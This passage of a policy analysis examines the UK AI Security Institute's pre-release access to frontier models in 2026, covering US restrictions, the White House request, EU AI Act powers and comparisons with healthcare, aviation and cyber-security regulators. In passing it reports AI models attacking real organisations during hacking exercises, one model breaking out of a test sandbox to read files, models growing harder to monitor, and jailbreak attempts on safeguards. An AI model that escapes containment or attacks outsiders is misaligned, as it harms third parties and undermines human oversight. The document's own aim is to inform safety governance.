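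AISI's own capacity could also shorten the time available for testing. Its staff work with several developers and have to build new exercises. If a model arrives while the right team is busy with another developer's model, part of the early access period passes with little testing.

A law requiring access before release would also have to fix a minimum period, because otherwise a company could comply by handing the model over the evening before. If Parliament had chosen 20 working days, OpenAI would have needed to give AISI a near-final Astra in early August or launch later than it did. A minimum period would remove the incentive to cut testing short, but it would also delay releases by companies that really do finish their models late, and make their customers wait longer.

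Drafters would then have to decide whether changing the model during those 20 days restarts the clock. If every change did, a company would lose a month by fixing a flaw that AISI had found, and might prefer to leave it alone. But a company could submit a rough version and finish the real one during the 20 days if no change restarted the clock. Restarting it for every change except fixes that respond to AISI's findings would remove the penalty for fixing those flaws and mostly prevent companies from submitting unfinished models, though AISI and the company would sometimes disagree about which changes were exempt.

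The most useful evidence for deciding between the two explanations would be the date on which a developer settled on the version it meant to release. The late finish would explain the short window if AISI usually received that version within a day or two of that date, but not if the developer had the finished model for three weeks before sharing it.

It would also help to know who else had the model and for how long. Developers often give favoured customers early access so that they can build products for launch day. A company that gave a bank a month with its model and AISI three days could hardly claim that the model had not been ready for AISI to test sooner. Comparing several releases might reveal more. Unfinished work should shorten testing time about equally for harmless and dangerous models, whereas a company avoiding bad news would leave the least time for the models that worried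 it most. It also matters whether AISI asked for more time, especially if it asked because it had just found something serious and the company launched anyway.

AISI and the developers already have these dates. Narayan's reason for silence was that the government does not comment on models while AISI is testing them, but that reason is much weaker once a model is on sale. Publishing the number of days would not reveal trade secrets or help criminals. OpenAI has already published the number for Apollo, in the same document that omits it for AISI.

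## When access stopped: September and October 2026

In September 2026 AISI did not have access to one of the strongest American models when it launched, and then learned that the White House wanted it to wait for access to others too. The US government had already interrupted foreign access to new models once that summer. That interruption had little to do with AISI, but it helps explain why a developer might comply with an informal request.

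### The June restrictions

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic releases models of this class as Fable, for general use, and as Mythos, with looser safeguards for vetted users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the use of US export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

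The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own staff, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter did not explain the national security concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the bypass minor. AISI, the US government and private testers had all tried to break those safeguards in the weeks before launch. Thorough testing by two governments therefore did not stop one of them from restricting access afterwards.

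Anthropic complied but objected to how the government had acted. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The US government backed down in stages, ending the order after 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government allowed a partial release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted all restrictions on both models on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide.

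The Trump administration also made informal requests. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a limited rollout of its next model at the administration's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the company had made clear that this was "not our preferred long term model". Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. On 4 August officials met technology leaders to finalise a pre-release security review for closed models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that it was unclear how the White House would enforce the process or whether it would ever publish the details.

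Some people in Britain saw the danger early. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggested that the June order might be "the tip of the spear". Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported that on 7 July the House of Commons science committee cited the American restrictions when it warned that partners could cut off Britain's access to important technology "at a whim". The committee was mainly concerned with research and economic independence, and it wanted a plan to build British capability.

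AISI itself seemed to have kept its access. It ran hacking tests on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released that summer, and Anthropic reported the tests in the model's system card. AISI was also testing Mythos 5 in late July.

### Mythos 5.1 launches without British tests

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American organisations had (cited in Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). This broke with Anthropic's recent practice.

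Anthropic gave no public reason. At launch, it had said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. That restriction explains why British companies could not use the model, but not why AISI couldn't. As eWeek pointed out, AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction.

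The model was ready for outside testers well before the launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models includes a report from METR, which had access to Mythos 5.1 and its reasoning over 10 business days. If those days all fell before 1 September, METR must have started by about 18 August. Other private testers attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak. In the sections on these tests, Anthropic credits four outside organisations, but not AISI.

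The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working closely with the industry, "including Anthropic", and had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. In private, officials were apparently more worried. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says they feared that American developers were turning protectionist in line with the Trump administration. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports a related fear that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models.

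People outside government disagreed about what had gone wrong. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on companies to volunteer access "has no teeth" and that testing should be mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute attributed the problem to the US government, which increasingly treats its country's lead in AI as a security asset and could see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

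### The White House request

On Thursday 24 September, two days after Burnham met Donald Trump at the United Nations, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to review the models first because the companies were American, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models.

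This makes practical sense, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in American government systems too, and officials might want to fix those flaws before anyone else has the model. The argument is weaker for AISI, a close ally's security body that had already tested several such models, but officials could accept it without being hostile to British testing.

A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Neither developer would comment. Based on Mythos 5.1, Politico's sources thought that Anthropic had so far complied with the request.

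Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the White House's request to these launches and described Opus 5.5 as the second model that Anthropic had declined to submit that month. But Politico's report concerned what the White House had asked for, and neither company confirmed to Kelly that it had kept these three models from AISI.

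### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. According to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access "without running afoul" of the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that Narayan had lobbied privately for this. The September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Butcher also lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose models AISI could test again.

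Narayan confirmed the news in a speech the next day and raised possible changes to a cyber security bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. It is unclear from this wording whether AISI had the models before their release, because its staff could have been testing models already on sale.

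Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the newest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives.

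The following month AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it, so early access did return for at least one of the two companies.

### Which models AISI missed, and for how long

The 17-day figure often given for AISI's loss of access, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri used in November, is the time between two newspaper stories. Politico reported the White House's request on 24 September, and the Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October. The White House made the request some time before the first story, and AISI may have received models before or after the second.

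The gap for Mythos 5.1 was longer. The reported reversal came 40 days after its launch. AISI published test results for the model on 23 October, 52 days after launch, so it must have had access by then. If AISI would normally have started when METR did, its delay was about two weeks longer than these figures.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? | Later evidence of access |
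|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer | Yes | Not needed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Reportedly not | AISI published results on 23 October |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Apparently not | On general release from 1 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Not needed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unclear | AISI published results on 23 October |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear | Unclear |
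| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes | Not needed |

Mythos 5.1 is the only well-reported case of a model that AISI did not get to test. Fable 5.1 is probably a second case, because the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. News reports treated the gap as affecting a restricted product for a few American organisations, but the same model went on general release that day with more filters. AISI could then use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but it could not remove the filters to examine the underlying model, which it had been doing with Mythos 5 in July.

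The missing tests mattered more than usual because Mythos 5 had attacked real people and organisations during AISI's exercises in July. Five weeks later, Anthropic launched the model's successor without AISI having examined it. In Anthropic's own tests, the new model was better at hacking than Mythos 5, writing working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser in 98% of attempts, compared with 88.4%. An outside tester also saw it break out of a restricted test environment to read files. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated it low severity.

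AISI would probably have had to work around two pauses in hacking tests, but these don't seem to explain why it didn't test Mythos 5.1. AISI had paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident, and Anthropic had paused some external hacking evaluations. During the same weeks, however, AISI was testing Astra in simulated exercises that could not harm outsiders, and it could presumably have run the same exercises on Mythos 5.1.

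### Was this standing policy?

The American official's claim that the White House had done this with "every new frontier model" is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of Opus 5 and Astra before their releases. Astra came out only three weeks before the official spoke. OpenAI had published AISI's findings in Astra's system card, so the White House almost certainly knew about that test.

The claim makes more sense if the policy concerned the order of testing. The White House asked the companies to wait until American agencies had finished, not to shut AISI out for good. Perhaps the agencies had finished with Opus 5 and Astra early enough to leave AISI some time, but had not finished with Mythos 5.1. Nobody has published the dates that would confirm this. The administration may also have adopted the policy only recently, or applied it unevenly, and the official may have made it sound more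 settled than it was.

A rule that American agencies test first could still do AISI a lot of harm. AISI would get only the time left between the end of their review and launch, which could be a day or nothing. The stated aim of securing American systems first would make the wait longer, because fixing flaws across a government takes much longer than finding them. Britain could keep its agreements with every developer and still lose most of the time that makes early testing useful.

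Developers may again share models with AISI before release, but it is unclear from the reports of the reversal whether American testers still go first. The dates on which each government receives the next few models would show how much Narayan's lobbying achieved.

### A foreign government or an unwilling company

Supporters of a legal right to test see the episode as confirming their basic complaint about relying on companies' goodwill. AISI lost access to an important model without public warning, and Britain had no legal remedy or power to require an explanation. The public learned of the loss from a newspaper a week after the model launched. The episode also weakens the argument that Britain should protect its access by not legislating, since it had passed no testing law and lost some access anyway.

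Defenders of cooperation can answer that the developers remained willing to work with AISI. OpenAI gave it access to Astra in the same period, and Anthropic kept working with it on their investigations of Mythos 5, which both organisations published in October. A company trying to escape British scrutiny would be unlikely to do that. On this view, the White House was blocking access, no British law could bind it, and ministers resolved the problem by talking to the Americans.

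This is probably right about the request reported on 24 September, but it is less certain for Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that Anthropic restricted the model because of an order from the White House. The other reports do not establish this, and they describe a request, not an order. Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the US government makes American pressure the most likely cause. But the company might have restricted the model on its own initiative because it had seen in June what the Commerce Department could do to it. Or officials might have asked Anthropic in August and OpenAI only later, which would explain why AISI got access to Astra.

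If Anthropic was being cautious, the distinction between an unwilling company and a foreign government becomes less useful. A developer that fears its own government may drop a voluntary commitment to another government before anybody asks it to, and it loses little because Britain cannot penalise it. Even a developer with sincere goodwill towards AISI may withdraw access whenever Washington seems likely to object.

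The evidence that diplomacy restored access is also thin. It comes mainly from the British side, and Narayan had an obvious interest in taking credit. If the hold was always meant to last only until American reviews finished, some of those 17 days may just have been the time the reviews took. The US government was also changing its attitude for its own reasons. On 9 October, two days before the news of the reversal, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Still, the Telegraph described a reversed decision, and the two governments had been talking for weeks, so they presumably influenced each other.

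Even if lobbying did work, one success is too little evidence to judge how often it would work again. Burnham and Trump had met in September, and the two governments were talking to each other about AI. The same appeal might fail during a trade dispute, or if American officials thought a British report had embarrassed one of their companies.

The episode also did not test the case that most worries supporters of a law, in which a developer refuses access because it expects AISI to find something bad. OpenAI and Anthropic may behave very differently when the pressure comes from their own commercial interests. The episode is equally poor evidence of how they would respond to a British legal duty, because they had no such duty to weigh against the American request.

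The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either when it began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks. This suggests that Anthropic was not singling Britain out. The EU already has binding rules for powerful models, but ENISA does not enforce them, so this doesn't show that a legal power had failed.

### What a British legal power would have changed

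Even if Parliament had already given AISI the power to compel access, it would probably have made no difference in June. The Commerce Department's order was binding, so Anthropic would have had to break American law to comply with a British demand. Almost any American company would risk a British fine rather than an American prosecution. Sending testers to San Francisco would not have helped either, because the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Burnham's later idea of embedding independent experts in the labs has the same weakness if the experts are British.

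September was different, because the White House had only made a request. A company with no legal duty to Britain has little reason to refuse its own government a favour. A company with such a duty could have told the White House that waiting would break the law in an important market. Some companies would welcome that excuse, and Altman's complaint in June suggests that OpenAI did not like these arrangements. But the administration could then have turned the request into an order, as it had already shown itself willing to do. A British legal power would help most against mild American pressure, and might sometimes provoke stronger pressure.

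The duty's effect would also depend heavily on how Parliament defined the models it covered. If it applied to products sold in Britain, it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. If it applied to the underlying model, it would have covered the model that Mythos 5.1 shares with Fable 5.1, assuming that Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 to British customers. AISI could then have demanded the shared model with its filters off, which is close to what Mythos 5.1 is. The second definition seems better, since a company could otherwise avoid testing by renaming the riskier version of a model and offering it to fewer customers.

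Anthropic could still have avoided this problem by keeping Fable 5.1 off the British market until Washington let AISI test it. If that had taken as long as it did in the real episode, British customers would have waited about 40 days for a model that people elsewhere were already using. Jonathan Reynolds fears roughly this outcome, though a 40-day delay is much milder than losing frontier models for good. AISI would have gained little from the wait unless Anthropic was still willing to change the model after selling it elsewhere for six weeks.

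Penalties would have come too late to save the tests. Mythos 5.1 had been out for a week by the time the Financial Times published its story, and even a quick court case would probably have outlasted the interruption. A legal power would have been useful mainly beforehand, by making Anthropic expect a penalty when it decided in August who should test the model. It might also have required the company to tell ministers that it was withholding a model and why, which would have been useful even if AISI had to wait.

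The power might have been more useful in the negotiations. Without it, Narayan could offer the Americans only AISI's expertise and Britain's friendship, which they already had. If the developers had faced delays or fines in Britain, they would have had a commercial reason to lobby the White House for AISI. Ministers could also have offered to suspend the duty for any model that American agencies had tested, in exchange for the results and a fixed date for British access.

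However, American officials could have taken a British law compelling access badly. If McBride is right, they already suspected foreign testers of trying to govern American technology, and such a law would have seemed to confirm it. The American lawyer Preston Byrne hinted at this reaction in September, when he suggested on X that Britain might get software earlier if it regulated online speech less heavily. His post was not government policy. But the White House had restored AISI's access once, when it had nothing to lose by doing so, and British ministers would have had to judge whether it would do the same for a country that was threatening to fine American companies.

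## Whether legal compulsion makes companies less candid

The strong claim for cooperation is that compulsion would leave testers with less than they have now. The best evidence for checking this comes from places where the law already compels disclosure. The European Union has been able to compel tests of frontier models only since August 2026, so its record is short. Hospitals, airlines and factories have much longer records, but they are less like AI developers.

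### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains the powers that the Commission's AI Office gained on that date. The office can demand documents and information (Article 91), test a model or appoint experts to do so (Article 92), and require a developer to reduce a risk or, at worst, withdraw a model from the European market (Article 93). The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

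The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the EU's AI Office to test a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a risk of large-scale harm, particularly after a warning from the EU's panel of scientific experts. It does not set up routine inspections before every launch. The office must consult a board of member states before testing, and its request for access must include reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. Before requesting access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. This power is better suited to investigating a model that has already caused concern, whereas AISI's agreements are aimed at the weeks before release.

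The EU found a way around one objection to compulsion, that drafters can list only what they know about. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows testers to ask for weights, source code, the ability to change a system's state while it runs, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can therefore demand access to internal tools that engineers invent later, without anyone amending the law. Developers may not add technical limits that interfere with proper testing, and the Commission can make them switch off any logs of what its testers do. On paper, this goes well beyond AISI's known access, which has not included a model's internals.

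The regulation is much less helpful to an engineer who wants to mention a hunch. The Commission both tests models and fines their developers. It must protect business secrets from disclosure, but it may use what it learns to prove an infringement. Requesting access to a model or inviting its developer to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine. A company that volunteers documents also agrees that outside lawyers for another company under investigation may read them. EU law therefore protects confidentiality but doesn't stop the Commission from using what companies share against them. If fear of punishment makes companies guarded, they are likely to be guarded with the Commission.

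### What the Commission has asked for

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power. Mätzler describes supervision before that date as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU, so this is a view from the companies' side. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

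Virkkunen also said the Commission had not sent requests to every developer, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). If so, developers that talked to the Commission early avoided a formal demand. A regulator can reward openness this way, but a body with no power to make formal demands cannot.

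The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins. In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their models. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which cites Euronews. In November the Commission sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December it was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations within the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

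Both sides of the British argument can cite these events. The companies volunteered some documents to a body that could fine them, which would be less likely if the strong claim were true. But the documents did not satisfy the Commission, which had to ask again. The first answers might have been evasive, or the second round of questions might have been ordinary follow-up. Outsiders can't tell which, because neither the questions nor the replies are fully public.

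One drawback of compulsion, already visible in the dispute, is that a company can argue about whether it has to answer if it doubts the Commission's authority. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is testing it (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026; Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). AISI investigated very similar behaviour with Anthropic that autumn without any argument over its authority, because it was not claiming any.

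### Did the threat of fines silence anyone?

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that by 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents. Both companies knew that the Commission could not yet fine them but would gain the power to do so two days later.

OpenAI and Anthropic went on making damaging disclosures after the European Commission gained the power to fine them. In September, when that power was already weeks old, OpenAI published AISI's unflattering findings on GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic withdrew its reassuring explanation for its own models' break-ins. The absence of a British penalty is therefore not enough to explain their openness. Voluntary testing in London also continued, and AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

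I think this is the best evidence from the AI industry against the strong claim, although it covers only four months. The companies may have doubted that the Act applied to their incidents, so the threat may have been weaker than it looks. They were also under heavy public pressure to explain themselves. And a published assessment, which lawyers have presumably read, is very different from an engineer's passing remark to a tester. The EU's experience so far suggests that a threat of fines does not stop companies from admitting serious failures that are likely to come out anyway. It provides very little evidence about whether they would disclose problems that only they know about.

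The Commission may also be too weak for its threat to change much. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about a third as many as AISI has technical staff. A parliamentary answer put the number working on AI safety slightly higher, at 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In November campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

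Better access would not fully solve this. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that a developer has to decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop looking for a problem. The EU AI Act does not make companies disclose these as decisions. An inspector could read every file about a model and still not know that the team stopped testing early because the launch was close, which a candid engineer could easily tell them.

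### Who got the models first

Britain has generally received the strongest models before the EU. In the EU, they have gone to the cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act.

| Model | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mythos (April 2026) | Among the first testers outside the US | No access reported |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Testing it by late July | Testing it by 10 September |
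| GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | Before release | Within about a week of release |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) | Not before release; results published 23 October | Did not have it on 10 September |

The table is weaker evidence than it first appears for Narayan's view that cooperation gets Britain access that others lack. Most of the EU's wait for Mythos came before the AI Office had its powers, when ENISA was relying on goodwill just as AISI was. For those months the table compares two voluntary arrangements, of which Britain's worked better.

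Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations, at the end of May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). They then negotiated for months over what ENISA could do with the model. The American export order in June added to the delay (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). On 1 July, the day after Washington lifted the restrictions, the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

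The Commission had been using its future powers as a threat since the spring. Its spokesperson said that once those powers took effect, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got the model less than six weeks after the powers took effect. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that the Commission has not said whether the pressure worked or Anthropic would have agreed anyway.

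OpenAI moved much faster under the same law, probably because it was more willing. In May the Commission's spokesperson had contrasted OpenAI's proactive offer of access with the less advanced talks with Anthropic (KFGO). Astra was also easier to share, since OpenAI was putting it on sale while Anthropic was restricting Mythos 5 to a small group. Each company's attitude and product seem to explain more of the difference than the law does.

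AISI also had advantages unrelated to its lack of powers. It had worked with these developers for years, employed some of their former staff and could offer them expert tests. ENISA wanted Mythos mainly to protect European networks, and Techzine reports that Anthropic limited ENISA to defensive use. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which safeguards ENISA's copy has, so ENISA's access may also be more limited than AISI's.

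A fair comparison would require the AI Office to have demanded access to a model under Article 92, but all the uses of its powers reported by early December were requests for information. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the office has also been looking for experts to advise it on "embedded evaluations" of high-risk models, which suggests that it is still working out how to use its testing power.

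### Do companies withhold products from countries with strict rules?

Some statistics support Jonathan Reynolds's warning that Britain could lose access to frontier models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The paper tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets mainly to regulation.

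Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites the 7% and 11% figures as a reason to worry about a proposed British power to have models tested. The study gives that argument little support. Most of the delays came from data protection laws, particularly as they apply to training on personal data, and Britain had no AI law to account for its 7%. Products that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than those that handle text.

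The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release. This offers limited reassurance, because their data end before the Commission could fine anyone, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the eight years they studied.

The delays also seldom affected the most capable models, which matter most here. Britain never waited for the top-ranked model on a standard index of capability. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though European software developers could build on the model from the first day. Meta had the highest rates of delay, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays have become rarer, and the researchers found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. They suggest that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle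 for Europe than European regulation, and the June export order came soon after the period they studied.

The study measures when the public could use a model, but testers' access can move in the opposite direction. AISI examined Mythos when hardly any British company could use it, and Fable 5.1 was released to the public apparently without AISI having tested it. A law might therefore delay products without hurting tests, or the reverse. The figures show that some companies will delay releases in a market whose rules are costly or unclear. A vague testing law would risk the same delays, probably more so in Britain, which is a smaller market than the EU.

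### Hospitals: compulsion and protection on the same day

England has turned a safety body that relied on cooperation into one that can compel evidence. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) began work in April 2017, investigating failures in care so that the health service could learn from them. Like AISI, it was not set up by an Act of Parliament and could not force anyone to talk. It also could not legally guarantee staff that what they told investigators would stay private.

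The Health and Care Act 2022 replaced it with the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which opened on 1 October 2023. Its investigators can enter premises, take documents and require people to answer questions. Anyone who obstructs them, refuses to comply without a reasonable excuse or knowingly gives false information commits an offence. The Act also prohibits HSSIB from disclosing the evidence it gathers, with limited exceptions, such as when there is a serious and continuing risk to patients or the High Court orders disclosure. Parliament evidently thought that people forced to speak would need more protection than people who volunteered.

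HSSIB has continued to complete investigations since 2023, so compulsion did not stop its work. It is much harder to say whether staff became more or less candid, because the powers and the protection started on the same day and should have opposite effects. If nurses now speak more freely, the protection may be the reason, and they might have spoken more freely still without the threat of an offence. Simply counting investigations or interviews before and after the change would not give a fair comparison, because maternity cases, which had made up most of HSIB's investigations, moved to a separate programme hosted by the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator. It would be more useful to compare refused interviews and late documents in similar cases before and after October 2023.

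The maternity programme sits inside a regulator and did not receive HSSIB's powers or its legal protection for evidence. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission as well. If that happens, HSSIB will be a better test than it is now of whether people stop talking to investigators who work for the regulator.

Britain could copy the combination of compulsion and protected evidence for AI, but the rest of the comparison is weaker. HSIB's early cooperation came mostly from public hospitals, which depend on the government for money and cannot move abroad. Its witnesses mainly feared blame for their own mistakes, whereas an engineer at an AI developer would be exposing their employer. HSSIB also investigates after something has clearly gone wrong, while AISI needs people to mention problems that may not exist.

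### Aviation: report to someone else

Aviation regulators can ground aircraft and end a pilot's career, yet pilots report their own mistakes in large numbers. American pilots came to do this through a scheme that began in 1975, when the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety problems directly to it. Many were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences. The following year the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports, because it knew aviation well and had no power to punish anyone.

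NASA removes details that identify people from the reports before it shares what it has learned. FAA rules prohibit the regulator from using the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who files within ten days can also avoid a penalty if the FAA discovers the violation some other way, as long as it was inadvertent and the pilot has had no recent violations. The protection is deliberately limited, so a pilot who flies drunk can still be punished after filing a report. NASA has received more than two million reports.

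Britain has had a similar confidential scheme, CHIRP, since 1982. It operates alongside rules inherited from the EU that legally require pilots, engineers and controllers to report certain types of incident within 72 hours. The same rules restrict punishment for honest mistakes revealed by those reports, but not for deliberate misconduct or extreme carelessness.

This history contradicts the simplest version of the strong claim, because candour has survived for decades alongside one of the toughest regulators in any industry. It also supports part of the partnership case. The FAA's own scheme struggled because the regulator itself was collecting people's reports of their own mistakes, and the problem was solved by having a different body collect them. This evidence suggests that who receives the information and what they may do with it matter more than whether a strict regulator exists elsewhere.

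The anonymity of aviation reporting schemes would be almost impossible to copy. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but if AISI passed on a warning about an unnamed company's newest model, everyone in the field could guess the company, and the company could often guess the engineer. Aviation schemes also protect individuals, who gain something personally by reporting. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes what is probably the nearest equivalent in AI, a confidential channel the EU has opened for people who work with developers and want to report violations. Employees can use it without their company's agreement, so it may bring out secrets the company would never share, but it will hardly make the company itself more trusting.

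Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, while a developer's staff run much less personal risk from a flaw in a model. The developer's managers have trade secrets to protect, which is mostly not the case at airlines.

### Cyber security: the British model closest to AISI

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the best British comparison. It was founded in 2016 as part of GCHQ, and its technical experts help organisations hit by cyber attacks. It is not a regulator and has taken care not to look like one. A company under attack has to decide quickly whom to call, and its lawyers may advise it to say nothing if asking for help could lead to a fine.

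Other bodies can impose those fines. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) punishes companies that fail to protect personal data, and requires them to report serious breaches within 72 hours. In September 2023 the ICO and the NCSC signed a memorandum on working together. The NCSC agreed not to pass on what an organisation had told it about an incident without that organisation's consent. The ICO agreed to give organisations credit for working with the NCSC, which could reduce a penalty.

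The NCSC still shares its expertise with regulators without revealing what particular victims have told it. It advises regulators on technical questions and gives them general information about threats. It also wrote the Cyber Assessment Framework, which several regulators use to judge whether essential services such as energy and water are secure. AISI could similarly write the tests that a regulator requires while keeping its own conversations with developers private.

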